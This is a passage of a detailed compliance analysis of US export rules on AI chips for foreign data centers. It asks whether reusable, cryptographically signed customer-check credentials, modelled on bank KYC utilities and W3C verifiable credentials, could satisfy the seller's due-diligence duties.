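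Chip sellers could agree on common questions more easily than banks did, because there are fewer of them and BIS has already set most of the questions. But under Note 3 each seller judges what is "sufficient", so a cautious one will keep asking for more than the shared standard contains. Sellers also add their own conditions, such as Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese business. The Nordic banks needed a competition authority's approval before they could work together. A joint venture among chip sellers might face harder questions, because one company dominates the market and the venture could decide who gets chips.

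### Services that outsiders tried to sell

Financial data companies have also tried to sell shared customer checks to banks. Refinitiv closed its service because it could not attract enough demand, and Bloomberg had already left the business for the same reason, according to CTMfile's *Refinitiv is getting out of KYC As A Service Solution*. Both companies had plenty of data and close relationships with banks, so a new issuer of compute credentials should not assume that sellers will sign up just because the product is sensible.

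McKinsey's *A KYC–AML utility* attributes earlier failures to complexity, data privacy and disagreement among members. McKinsey thinks banks can overcome these problems by working with regulators and using newer technology. But McKinsey sells advice to banks on such projects, and Singapore's banks worked with their regulator from the start.

The central database may be part of the trouble. CGAP's *KYC Utilities and Beyond*, from a research group on access to finance, argues that "utility" is too narrow an idea and that banks can share their checks in other ways. For example, five French banks set up a service called CordaKYC after a trial with 21 companies in December 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *Regional KYC utilities*. India instead requires financial firms to file their customers' records with a central registry. Most voluntary registries struggled to persuade banks to join. A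 compulsory one avoids that problem, but it needs a government with authority over every member. No government has that authority over chip sellers in several countries, although BIS comes closest because it controls the chips themselves.

Swift, the bank-owned network for payment messages, has a registry that is closer to a credential. A bank uploads documents about itself and decides which other banks may see them, much as Merbau would keep its own file and show it to sellers. This suits banks because each is both a customer and a checker, which gives it a reason to keep its file in order. Data centers could be in a similar position, since they buy chips and also have to check their own clients.

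Swift's head of KYC services, Bart Claeys, told Euromoney that the industry increasingly saw compliance as offering "no competitive advantage". Banks that believe this have little reason not to share their customer checks. Chip sellers have more to gain from keeping theirs separate, because smuggled servers sell for several times their normal price. A seller that asks few questions can win very large orders, which it would lose if every seller used the same strict check.

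### The Treasury's position in 2026

The American government has recently become more interested in reusable checks. On March 6, 2026, the Treasury sent Congress a report on tools for fighting criminal use of digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, according to Orrick's *Treasury issues GENIUS Act report on innovative methods to combat illicit finance* (2026). Congress had asked for the report in the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency).

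The U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) reports that about half of the more than 220 public comments raised digital identity. The Treasury supports the idea of portable credentials that one financial institution issues and others accept. It expects that such credentials, along with institutions relying more on each other's customer checks, would reduce repeated work. It also says cryptography could let a customer prove one fact without revealing others. But it acknowledges that portable tools "are still not widespread".

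Banks and suppliers gave the Treasury several reasons for this. Many wanted to know whether a credential may replace a copy of a physical identity document, and worried that bank examiners would object. One platform may not accept another's credentials. Old computer systems are expensive to adapt, especially for small banks, and some designs would create large stores of personal data that criminals would want to steal.

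The Treasury promised to issue guidance on how banks can use verifiable credentials within their existing identification programs, and to promote common international guidelines. It will also "explore working with Congress" on grants, and on ways to let outside companies verify identities and issue credentials that banks can accept. The last promise matters most to anyone hoping to copy the model, because the Treasury seems to think it may need Congress before a bank can fully accept an outside company's check. Current law therefore probably does not give such a check the same standing as one done by another bank.

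Some companies that sell these credentials have read the Treasury's report as a stronger endorsement than it is. Biometric Update's *Indicio, Idemia PS see opening for reusable digital identity after Treasury endorsement* presents the report as a sign that the technology is ready for real use. In it, Amit Sharma, an executive at Idemia Public Security, claims that an ordinary check of a retail customer costs $50 to $100 and takes three to ten days, while a fully automated one costs a few dollars and takes minutes. He has a product to sell, and his figures are for individuals. The Treasury's examples, such as mobile driver's licenses and selfies, are also mostly about individuals. The report includes organizations in its definition of digital identity but does not discuss how a credential would trace a company's owners, which is the most expensive part of checking a data center.

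Chip sellers would hesitate as banks do. Banks have had a reliance rule since 2003, yet many still want written assurance from their regulator before they trust a credential. A chip seller with no such rule has even more reason to wait for written assurance from BIS.

### When one sale is enough

A chip seller cannot recall chips it has shipped to a front company, whereas a bank can still freeze a money launderer's account. A single chip order can exceed 12 million in total processing performance (TPP).

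This is a weaker argument against reuse than it seems, because although a mistake in a shared check would mislead every seller, separate checks give a front company more chances to get through. Suppose a front company approaches four sellers, and each seller's own check has a 50% chance of exposing it. If the four checks are independent, the chance that at least one seller accepts the company is about 94%. If all four sellers use the same check, that chance falls to 50%, but a company that passes is accepted by all four. On average, two sellers are deceived in either case. A shared check is therefore more likely to stop a smuggler who needs only one shipment. But a smuggler who wants as many chips as possible, as Company-1's buyers allegedly did, could use a single false credential to buy from every seller that relies on it.

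The benefit depends on every seller requiring the credential and on the shared check being at least as good as the ones it replaces. If some sellers still made their own checks, a front company that failed the issuer's check could go to one of them. With orders this large, the issuer can afford a better check. In practice, four separate checks are rarely independent anyway, because the same forged lease may fool all of them.

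Through a utility, as Vixio describes it, a firm that discovers something disconcerting about a customer can share it with all the others. The Association of Banks in Singapore wanted a utility partly because criminals exploit the fact that one bank does not know what another has found. A credential gives firms no such warning, because the customer carries it and will show it only when doing so helps. If an issuer turns Merbau down, Merbau has nothing to present, and the next seller cannot tell whether Merbau failed a check or never applied for one.

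## Whether export law lets a seller rely on a credential

Unlike banks, chip sellers have no written rules on when they may rely on someone else's customer check. Note 3 to section 744.24 names no approved certificate or accredited checker. National Law Review's summary of the November 2026 rule reports no safe harbor (a promise not to penalize companies that take certain steps). A seller should therefore assume a credential has no special legal force. BIS can weigh it like any other document in the seller's file, looking at who made it, when, and whether it covers the point in dispute.

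### What a credential can prove

Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows, and BIS can infer knowledge if the seller ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Under BIS's general guidance, if nothing looks wrong, a seller may accept what the customer says without investigating further, unless the EAR expressly require more. Note 3 does require more for foreign data centers, so a seller needs evidence even when it has no suspicions, and a credential can supply some of that evidence.

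A credential will not protect a seller that has seen a red flag. Suppose an issuer signs a credential for Merbau in March that lists the Jakarta retailer as Merbau's only client with a Chinese parent. In May, while Merbau is ordering more servers, the seller's support engineers start getting questions from a company in Shenzhen that is apparently running jobs on Merbau's chips. The credential is genuine and has not expired, but the issuer knew nothing about this company. The seller has to find out why the company appears to be using the chips before it ships again. It could ask the issuer to investigate and sign a new statement. If it instead relies on the March credential and ships, BIS will have good evidence that it ignored a warning.

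A credential can resolve a red flag that the issuer has already looked into. Merbau, for example, shares its registered address with several hundred companies. If the issuer visited the office where Merbau's engineers work and recorded the visit, another seller has better evidence than Merbau's own explanation.

Some export restrictions apply regardless of what the seller knew. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) explains that the Entity List imposes strict liability, and the seller's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. If a credential wrongly clears a listed company, the seller has still broken the law, though it can argue for a smaller fine. The license requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries works in much the same way. The exemption depends on where the buyer's parent company is, so if a credential lists an American parent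 but the parent is actually in Dubai, the shipment still needed a license.

### Two readings of Note 3

Note 3 expects a seller to obtain "sufficient information from the foreign data center" about its KYC checks, and to be able to provide that information. The argument for accepting a credential starts with the word "information", because BIS could have required particular documents but did not. A red flag arises if the information is not enough "to verify compliance with this end use control", which mostly means showing that restricted companies get no more than 12 million TPP. An independent auditor who has read the client contracts can establish this better than a seller who has read a policy manual.

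BIS has also accepted that companies may use outside help with a similar problem. When it issued the Affiliates Rule, it recognized that the government's screening list would not show which unlisted companies a listed firm owned. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025) advises companies to use private screening services or work with someone who has access to them. Companies remain liable for mistakes but are not expected to do all the research themselves.

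The argument against relying on a credential starts from the words "from the foreign data center" and "that data center's". A credential comes from an auditor, not the data center, and the auditor may have checked the data center's ownership rather than its screening of clients. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* takes the note to mean that the seller must have the results of the data center's own client checks ready to show BIS on request. Jones Day reads it as a duty to ask whether the data center's customers are restricted. On either reading, a seller holding a signed statement that a data center "passed" has almost nothing to show BIS.

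The second reading fits the wording better, but it still allows a credential that covers the right facts. A signed report on how a data center screens its clients and what the screening found contains the information in Note 3, while proof of who owns the data center is not enough, however thorough. The data center would present the report itself, so the information would come from the data center in the ordinary sense. The quoted text of the note does not require the seller to have every client's name.

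For example, a data center in Norway might have 60 clients. A credential with the entry "customer screening: satisfactory" would fail under both readings. A useful one would record that on December 1 an auditor compared the client list with the billing records and traced the owners of all 60 clients. It would also record that three clients have Chinese owners, and that one of those three clients is a restricted company with access to 170 B200s, or 6.1 million TPP. It would describe how the operator screens new clients. The supporting ownership charts could replace names with code numbers.

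The seller must still "be able to provide" the information. If the auditor keeps the supporting file, the seller needs a contractual right to obtain it or to have the auditor send it directly to BIS. That right should last at least five years, which is how long the EAR require companies to keep export records. Without it, if the auditor closed or refused to cooperate, the seller would have a valid signature but could not produce the evidence supporting it.

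A seller can reduce the risk further by reading the data center's written screening procedures and asking a few questions about them. This takes an afternoon and lets the seller answer the best objection to the credential, that the seller never looked at the data center's actual checks. With the report, the file and that review, a seller has a good case under either reading, though BIS has not promised to accept it.

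### The foreign data center

A data center can hold a credential as a buyer of chips and accept credentials from its own clients. Accepting them is probably the more valuable use legally. A client may have five layers of owners in four countries, and a signed ownership chart from a competent issuer is better than any the operator's sales staff could assemble. If the chart is wrong and nothing else looked suspicious, the operator can argue that it did not know the client was restricted.

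The operator cannot make that argument about how much compute the client had, because it assigns the chips and sends the bill itself. A client's credential therefore cannot replace the operator's own running total of compute available to restricted companies.

Clients that train models for other companies are harder to check. An AI developer could show the data center operator an auditor's statement that none of its contracts involves a restricted company, without revealing the contracts. But the statement would be out of date as soon as the developer signed another customer, so the operator would need a contract that requires the developer to report new customers.

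An operator also has to be careful about presenting its own credential. Suppose an auditor correctly reported 6.1 million TPP in December, and in February the operator rents another 200 B200s to a Chinese company, raising the total to 13.3 million. If the operator then shows a chip seller the December credential without mentioning the new client, it misleads the seller, even though the credential has not expired. The EAR prohibit false or misleading statements to BIS, including those made through someone else, so the operator could be liable if the seller includes the credential in a license application.

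The US Bureau of Industry and Security lists temporary export bans and additions to the Entity List among the possible consequences for foreign firms involved in evasion. Either could be worse than a fine for a company whose business depends on American chips.

### The American cloud provider

Section 744.24 does not apply to machines inside the United States, so there is no EAR customer check there for a credential to replace. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's old advice on rented computing power to an opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The guide concludes that the November rule narrows this position considerably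 but does not overturn it entirely.

The provider still has reasons to check its customers. Sanctions law prohibits American companies from serving many named people and firms, and other parts of the EAR restrict the support Americans may give to foreign weapons programs and military intelligence. A credential can help the provider identify a customer, but a customer with verified owners can still plan a prohibited use.

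The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would create a more direct use for credentials. According to Blank Rome, it would require American providers and their foreign resellers to have a written customer identification program, similar to a bank's. Congress could also pass the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* predicts that the bill would add substantially to cloud companies' compliance work. The bill was in a Senate committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 unless it becomes law first.

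An American provider that operates a data center in Norway or Malaysia has the same duties under section 744.24 as a local operator. It may also be the exporter, in which case the "information from the foreign data center" comes from its own employees. It does not need a credential to identify itself, but an outside report on its client screening would be more convincing than an internal memo. The provider could use its clients' ownership credentials at all its sites, because a client's parent company is the same at each one.

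### What to ask BIS for

Companies can ask BIS to settle some of this before the comment period closes. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as January 18, 2027, while Morrison Foerster gives January 19. They probably differ because January 18, the sixtieth day after publication, is a federal holiday. Comments filed by Friday, January 15 would meet either deadline.

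The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes comments at regulations.gov under BIS-2026-0628. A data center that wants to use real client contracts to explain its difficulties can file a confidential version and a public one. The confidential file's name must begin with "BC" and the public one's with "P". BIS will publish any file with neither prefix, so misnaming the confidential version could reveal the data center's clients.

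The most valuable change would be a sentence in Note 3 protecting a seller that holds a recent report from a qualified independent issuer and has seen no unresolved red flag. A comment that asks only for "recognition of credentials" would achieve little, because BIS would have to work out the details itself. The comment should propose which facts the report must cover, how old it may be, who may issue it, and how BIS can get the supporting file. The ownership chart and the compute totals could have different age limits, since the totals can change whenever a data center signs a new client.

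BIS might find smaller requests easier to grant. It could confirm that information "from the foreign data center" includes a report the data center commissioned. It could also let sellers keep coded client lists if BIS can obtain the names, and set a minimum stake for ordinary shareholders of listed companies. Morrison Foerster also recommends commenting on the 12 million threshold and how operators add up compute across sites. A credential can give a seller a reliable total only if the issuer and BIS add up compute the same way.

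A proposed federal procurement rule under Section 5949, which bans federal purchases of products containing certain foreign-linked chips, would require contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains. Contractors would certify the result and have 72 hours to notify the government of covered chips (DLA Piper, 2026). They could "reasonably rely" on other firms' certifications made under the scheme, according to PRIA's *Government to Block Shady Semiconductors in Defense Contracts*, a summary from a service that tracks federal policy. A comment could borrow this wording for compute, letting sellers rely on a credential but requiring them to report quickly if they learn that it is wrong. BIS would also have grounds to insist on an expiry date, because a data center's clients change over time, unlike the maker of a chip.

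There is some precedent for the Bureau of Industry and Security granting such a request. The bureau wrote its January 2025 rule for foundries partly "in response to requests from the public" for more due diligence procedures. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the Commerce Department now emphasizes enforcement and engages less with industry.

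A company could instead ask BIS for an advisory opinion on its own credential. An opinion would help, but it would be less secure than a change to Note 3. Cloud companies received favorable opinions in 2009 and 2014, and BIS now says that some of the chip sales behind their services needed licenses anyway.

### Approvals that the government issues

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run its own form of reusable check for years. A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that BIS has examined in advance, so sellers can ship it approved goods without a separate license each time. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this program to data centers in certain countries, to make exports to them "quick and reliable".

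The approval covered any controlled item that a data center needed, including advanced chips, but excluded military goods in the EAR's "600 series". The Bureau of Industry and Security reserved it for "trusted end users that meet certain prerequisites". The Bureau asked applicants for details of their customers and security, and for the right to inspect the site. It could then examine a data center with four suppliers once, and all four could rely on the result.

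Sellers could safely rely on the approval because BIS, which issued it, would otherwise have decided each license. No private auditor can offer a seller that assurance. But BIS could withdraw the approval for reasons unrelated to the data center's conduct. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 updated the program, and the November 2026 rule abolished it along with most of the AI Diffusion framework, according to Katten. The program had lasted about 25 months, which is short compared with the life of a data center.

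The general VEU program for other buyers still exists, but its approvals can also be revoked. Three chip companies lost theirs in 2025, according to PRIA's *US Revokes Export Green Lights for Key Chinese Chip Giants*. A supplier that had planned shipments around those approvals would then have needed licenses to make them.

BIS uses a different kind of approval for chip designers. A foundry that makes an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a controlled data center chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. One way is to show that the chip came from an "approved" or "authorized" designer. Approved designers have applied to BIS and passed a review by the End-User Review Committee, a group of US agencies. Authorized designers qualify largely by location. According to Holland & Knight, they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in country group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of American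 allies.

Authorized status is temporary. Under an April 2026 rule in the Federal Register, eligible designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval, and those that apply count as authorized for 180 days. An Israeli designer needs full approval because Israel is in neither country group, and without that approval it faces immediate disruption under the November rule. Sorting by country takes little effort, but it can exclude a careful designer in Tel Aviv and let through a careless one in an eligible country.

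The November rule also made these statuses more important. National Law Review reports that BIS removed two other ways for foundries and packaging firms to overcome the presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the restricted country groups or the five newly controlled countries. Foundries therefore have to screen old design customers again for both locations. A designer's approval covers only the chip's origin, not who will buy the finished chip or rent time on it.

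For the United Arab Emirates, Holland & Knight describes an exception to the license requirement for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. If a preapproved server maker sells to a preapproved data center through a distributor that is not on the list, the exception would not apply. A sale could therefore fail to qualify even if everyone involved accepted the customer's credential.

The January 2026 rule on chips for China requires an independent private laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. The rule's license terms, as printed in the Federal Register, apply to "every shipment", so each shipment needs a new test. But the laboratory's accreditation carries over from one sale to the next unless BIS withdraws it.

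This is the closest model for independent credential issuers, because BIS would supervise them while they did the checks. But a chip measured in a laboratory will perform the same way next week. Someone checking a data center has to deal with people who may hide clients or forge contracts, and even honest findings can be wrong a month later. To accredit such issuers, BIS would need to read their files and repeat some of their checks, much as bank examiners do.

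| Approval | Issuer | Scope | Duration | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU | BIS | Most controlled goods for an approved data center, from any seller | October 2024 to November 2026 | BIS abolished the program |
| General VEU | BIS | Approved goods for a named buyer | Until withdrawn | BIS withdraws it; three companies lost it in 2025 |
| Approved chip designer | BIS, after committee review | Making and packaging the designer's chips | While on the list | BIS removes the designer |
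| Authorized chip designer | Nobody; mainly follows from location | As for an approved designer | 180 days for those that apply by December 31, 2026 | Time runs out, or the designer no longer qualifies |
| Preapproved entity, UAE | US government | Transactions in which every party has approval | While the approval stands | The government withdraws it |
| Testing laboratory | BIS accepts the laboratory | Tests of chips licensed for China and Macau | Each result covers one shipment | BIS withdraws acceptance |
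| Private credential | Auditor or other issuer | Evidence about a customer, with no effect on licenses | Until the issuer's expiry date | The issuer revokes it |

### When foreign law restricts the answers

The law may prevent a customer from answering the questions a seller needs to ask. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that companies cannot comply with that rule, now suspended, without learning the identity of a customer's ultimate owners. Note 3 raises the same difficulty about the owners of a data center's clients.

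In Europe the obstacle is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects an owner's name, birth date and home address, though not a company's name or headquarters. A European data center needs a legal basis for sending an owner's details to an American seller. The GDPR recognizes a "legal obligation" as a basis only if it comes from EU or national law, so a duty under American export law does not qualify. The data center would usually have to rely on its legitimate interests, send no more than necessary, and use an approved arrangement for transfers to the United States.

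A credential can avoid much of this. It might record that a person living in China owns 18% of a client without identifying that person. Screening against the Entity List requires names, but an auditor in Europe could run the search and report only the result. The auditor would have to repeat the search whenever the list changed, because the seller could not run it without the names.

Chinese law creates a harder conflict. The Data Security Law prohibits organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official permission, and China's privacy law has a similar rule for personal information. A shareholder in Shenzhen may be willing to show its papers to a business partner, but not to one that must be able to pass them to BIS. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 also forbids carrying out foreign measures that China considers discriminatory,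 and lets companies harmed by them sue in Chinese courts. A cloud provider with a subsidiary in Shanghai takes a risk if it tells a Chinese client in writing that it is ending service because of an American rule.

The EU's blocking statute is less of a problem because it bars European companies from complying with certain American measures on Cuba and Iran, and does not normally prevent them from asking about Chinese owners.

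To reduce these conflicts, companies can use registers outside China for as much of the ownership chart as possible, and have a Chinese law firm advise on what information may leave the country. They can also ask every client the same ownership questions, whatever its nationality, which makes a claim of discrimination harder to sustain. Before the service begins, they can agree by contract what the client will disclose and to whom. This agreement is much harder to get once the client is using the chips.

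If the client still cannot answer, a foreign ban on disclosure is no excuse, because Note 3 treats a data center that is unable to answer like one that refuses. The seller can apply for a license and explain the problem, as BIS provided for in the Affiliates Rule. According to Mondaq, an applicant that could not determine an ownership percentage had to describe its inquiries and explain why they failed. A foreign ban is a reasonable explanation, but BIS may still refuse the license.

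An operator that doesn't know who owns a client can sometimes manage by assuming the client is restricted. The Norwegian data center already provides 6.1 million TPP to a restricted company. If a client with 100 B200s will not reveal its owners, counting it as restricted too brings the total to 9.7 million. That is below the threshold whoever the owners are, and the seller can record the calculation as its answer to the red flag. If the client has more than 163 B200s, the seller needs either the owners' names or a license.

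## Designing a reusable credential for compute customers

Suppose Merbau AI, the fictional Singapore company, shows a credential to its next chip seller. No export rule gives the credential legal force, so its value as evidence depends on who signed it, which facts it contains, how old those facts are, and whether the firm presenting it is really Merbau. Technical standards now cover most of the signing and checking, but the designer still has to make the hardest choices.

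### Who should sign it

The strongest issuer would be a government agency, especially BIS, which can demand answers and punish lies. But BIS has abolished its approval program for data centers, and many foreign companies would hesitate to give an American enforcement agency their full shareholder records. Singapore's company registry could sign the information it holds on Merbau, but that covers much less than the full ownership chart.

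The first seller could issue the credential most cheaply because it has already checked the customer. But it has an incentive to approve the customer, since it stands to receive about $30 million from the sale, and its staff may help with a fraud, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Honest sellers also have a reason not to sign, because signing saves a competitor money and exposes the signer to a lawsuit if the check was wrong. More realistically, the first seller could give Merbau a dated copy of the papers it collected, and Merbau could pass them to an independent issuer.

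Sellers could also set up an industry body that writes one list of questions and pays for the checks from members' fees. Customers would then not be paying the firm that judges them, and the body would notice if a company it had rejected applied again. But a competition authority might object, and sellers that profit from asking few questions would have no reason to join.

That leaves an independent checker, such as an audit firm. It earns nothing from the chips and can hire people who read Chinese share registers. But the customer pays the checker, so a dishonest customer can look for a lenient one. Somebody therefore has to accredit the checkers and inspect their work, and as of December 2026 nobody does this for compute.

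The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide, is a working model for company identity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system. According to the GLEIF working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (Griffin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026), a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees the foundation, and qualified private firms issue digital credentials to companies. For compute, governments could similarly set the standard, an accreditor could inspect the issuers, and private firms could make the checks. This seems the best arrangement because issuers would be inspected without BIS having to make every check itself.

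The seller's software then needs to know which issuers the accreditor has approved. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is drafting a format for this called Recognized Entities. It could be used to show that an issuer is recognized to assess conformance to a particular standard (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026, *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1*). Until an accreditor for compute exists, each seller has to keep its own list of trusted issuers.

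### What the issuer should attest

The credential should list the issuer's findings about the customer rather than an overall verdict, so that sellers with different questions can use it. Each finding should include the date of the check and the evidence behind it. The issuer should also state what it did not check, because a seller might otherwise assume that a signed credential covers everything.

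Facts that can change between two sales are better left out of the credential. Griffin and colleagues report a distinction that Marija Vlajković of the World Bank made about payments by AI agents. A company's authority and an officer's role are fairly stable, so an issuer can put them in a credential. Sanctions lists, budgets and the status of other parties change too often, so someone has to check them at each transaction. By the same logic, Merbau's credential should contain the verified names of its owners but not the result of screening those names.

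Ownership charts suit the W3C format well. As Alkhraishi and colleagues explain, each claim links a subject to a value, and the value can be another entity with claims of its own. "Merbau AI is owned by Merbau Holdings" can lead to "Merbau Holdings is 18% owned by a company in Shenzhen", and so on up the chain. But the W3C has not defined terms for compute customers, so issuers and sellers would have to agree on a vocabulary, including whether "owner" means a holder of shares, votes, or either. Otherwise, two honest issuers could report different ownership percentages for the same company.

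The *Identity, Credential and Access Management Document* (2024) from Gaia-X, a European association for data and cloud services, shows how little a basic company credential contains. Its example has the company's name, a link to its registration number, and the regions of its headquarters and legal address. A chip seller could find most of this in a public register.

The LEI reliably distinguishes Merbau AI from other companies with similar names, but it doesn't replace the ownership search. The public LEI data can list a company's direct and ultimate parents, but only parents that include the company in their consolidated accounts, so it would not show the Shenzhen investor with 18% of Merbau Holdings or the Hong Kong money in the fund. A company has to renew its LEI record every year, and many let it lapse. A lapsed code still identifies the company, but nobody has recently confirmed the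 address and parent in the record, so the seller should check the renewal date.

### Tying the credential to Merbau and its staff

Anyone can copy a signed file, and the issuer's signature on the copy will still be valid. So the seller also needs proof that the credential is being presented by the company it was issued to.

To prove that the credential belongs to it, Merbau creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps the secret key in a hardware device, and the issuer puts the matching public key in the credential. When Merbau wants to buy chips, the seller sends it a random number. Merbau signs the number with its secret key, and the seller checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copies the credential file can't pass this test without the device. Alkhraishi and colleagues compare the test to a police officer checking the photograph on a driver's license against the driver's face.

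This proves only that someone with access to the device answered, so the issuer has to confirm at the start that the device belongs to Merbau and that a director controls it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes digital identity guidelines, whose fourth revision was completed in 2025. They define separate levels for how carefully an organization verified a person's identity and how securely that person logs in. The highest identity level requires a trained agent to deal directly with the person, and the highest login level requires a key that cannot leave its device. An issuer could require the top level of both for anyone who can use Merbau's key, and state this in the credential. The guidelines cover people, so they have no level for an ownership search.

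Merbau's employees also need different powers. The director who controls the company's key might never buy anything, and the purchasing manager should not be able to sign share transfers. GLEIF's verifiable LEI (vLEI), a digital version of the LEI, has separate credentials for these roles. One kind identifies people in official positions, such as a chief financial officer. Another lets these people give an employee or partner a role for a particular purpose, such as ordering up to $5 million of servers. If the purchasing manager leaves, Merbau revokes that role and keeps its ownership credential.

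The vLEI does not use the W3C format, so a seller would need a second set of software to check it. GLEIF built it on a different format, in which each credential links back to the one that authorized it. The issuer could remove the need for extra software by checking the officer's vLEI itself and recording the result, but a seller would then learn of the manager's departure only when the issuer did.

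#### A token that anyone can use

Some products sold as reusable KYC don't bind the check to the customer's cryptographic key. *Reusable KYC*, a page from the identity verification company Didit, describes how one business passes a finished check to another. The first business creates a token that names the receiving application. The receiver redeems it for a copy of the record, which for a company includes the documents and the checks on key people. The token is a bearer credential, so whoever has it can use it. It lasts between 60 seconds and 24 hours, and nobody can revoke it.

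This design is reasonable for its purpose. Only the named receiver can redeem the token, so it is of little use to a thief, and its short life further limits the damage. The receiver can keep the original decision or send the case to its own reviewers. A business can also share a failed check, which a customer holding its own credential would not do.

A token that lasts a day would suit chip sales badly, because Merbau doesn't know in January which seller it will use in May. The expiry time is also easy to misread, because it applies to the token, not the check. Didit requires a finished check but lists no maximum age for it, so a business could create a new one-hour token for a company it last examined two years ago. If the original record is later updated to show a change of owner, the update might not reach a receiver that already has its copy.

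| | Key-bound credential | Didit's share token |
|---|---|---|
| Who presents it | The customer, using its secret key | Anyone who has the token |
| Who can accept it | Any seller that trusts the issuer | One application named in advance |
| Life | Weeks or months | 60 seconds to 24 hours |
| Withdrawal | The issuer can revoke it | Impossible; it expires |
| A stolen copy | Useless without the key | Usable, but only at the named application |

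### What each party gets to see

Merbau would rather not give every seller the founder's home address or the name of every investor. Selective disclosure lets it reveal some facts in a credential and withhold the rest, and the issuer's signature still covers all of them.

The most mature method is SD-JWT. The issuer attaches a long random number to each fact, such as "electronics company, Shenzhen, 18%", and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The issuer then signs the list of codes instead of the facts. To reveal one fact, Merbau sends the seller the fact and its random number. The seller runs both through the same function and checks that the resulting code is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, a seller could uncover a hidden percentage by trying every value from 0 to 100 until a code matched.

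Letting Merbau decide what to withhold is dangerous. If it could hide the Shenzhen investor, the seller would see a valid credential with a Singaporean founder and no sign of Chinese money. So the designer has to decide which facts a customer can never hide. For compute, these should include the headquarters, each owner's country and percentage stake, and the total share held from Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The software can make owners' names optional, but a seller has to ask for them before it can screen anyone. If Merbau refuses, the seller should treat the refusal as an unanswered question.

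Different parties need different parts of the credential. The chip seller needs the chart and the names. Merbau's landlord in Singapore needs the countries and percentages to answer Note 3, and Merbau's bank may need only proof of registration. None of them needs the founder's home address, so that can stay in the issuer's file.

With SD-JWT, two sellers that share records can tell they saw the same credential, because the signature is the same each time. A newer method called BBS prevents this matching by letting the holder create a different proof for each seller. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that the W3C's version of BBS cannot become a standard until the Internet Engineering Task Force finishes the underlying technique. Merbau has no reason to wait for that, since it gives every seller its name anyway, though a person proving their age to websites might want to.

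### From signature to sale

Suppose Pelita Assurance, a fictional audit firm in Singapore, is the issuer. The process then runs as follows.

1. Pelita finishes its check, signs the credential with its own secret key and sends it to Merbau.
2. Merbau stores the credential in a wallet, which is software that holds credentials and gives access to the key in the hardware device.
3. A seller sends Merbau's wallet a request that lists the facts it wants and includes a new random number.
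4. An authorized employee approves the request. The wallet returns the credential, the facts to be revealed, and a signature made with Merbau's key. That signature covers the random number and the seller's name, so nobody can reuse the reply elsewhere.
5. The seller's software tests Pelita's signature, Merbau's signature, the dates and the revocation list, and confirms that Pelita is an approved issuer.
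6. A compliance officer reads the facts and decides what else to ask.

The messages in steps 3 and 4 follow OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0, a final specification from the OpenID Foundation (2025). The specification supports several credential formats, including the W3C's.

Software can do all of step 5 in about a second, but only if someone programs every test. One sample credential in the Gaia-X document begins on April 1, 2024 and ends on January 1, 2024. This is obviously a mistake in the example, but a signature over those dates would still be valid. Gaia-X also recommends an end date without requiring one, so a compute seller's software should reject any credential that lacks one.

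The seller also needs to be sure it has Pelita's real public key. In the Gaia-X design, issuers publish their keys on their own websites, so an attacker who took over Pelita's web address could publish a false key and sign as Pelita. If an accreditor published the keys of all approved issuers, the attacker would have to deceive the accreditor too.

#### Revocation

Each credential has a numbered position in a status list that the issuer publishes and signs. The W3C's version is a row of ones and zeros, in which a one at Merbau's position means that Pelita, the issuer, has revoked Merbau's credential. The seller downloads the whole list, so Pelita doesn't learn which customer the seller is checking. The standard requires at least 131,072 positions for the same reason. Pelita will never have that many customers in this market, but a list of that length is still a small file.

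A second list can mark suspensions, which Pelita can undo. Pelita might suspend Merbau's credential, for example, if it heard a rumor of a share sale and needed a week to find out whether Merbau had a new owner.

Software often keeps an old copy of a list to save time, so a revoked credential will pass until the copy is replaced. Griffin and colleagues argue that designers should explicitly choose the acceptable delay based on how often parties act, whether they can reverse a transaction, and how easily they can recover a loss. By these criteria, a chip seller should download a fresh list when it signs the contract and again on the day it ships, because it cannot get the chips back. One check a day is probably enough for a cloud provider, since it can cut a customer off.

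Revocation works only if the issuer hears about changes in ownership. Pelita's contract should require Merbau Holdings to report any share sale within a few days, and let Pelita suspend the credential if Merbau stops responding.

The seller should save everything it relied on: the credential, Merbau's signed reply, and the status list with the time it was downloaded. A year later, the live list will show only whether the credential is still valid, not whether it was valid at the time of the sale. If Pelita's secret key leaks, someone could also forge a credential with an old date. The W3C is drafting a defense in which issuers publish short fingerprints of the credentials they have signed, so a forgery made later would have no fingerprint on the earlier list. This matters more in export control than in most fields because companies must keep their records for five years.

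### Which parts are ready

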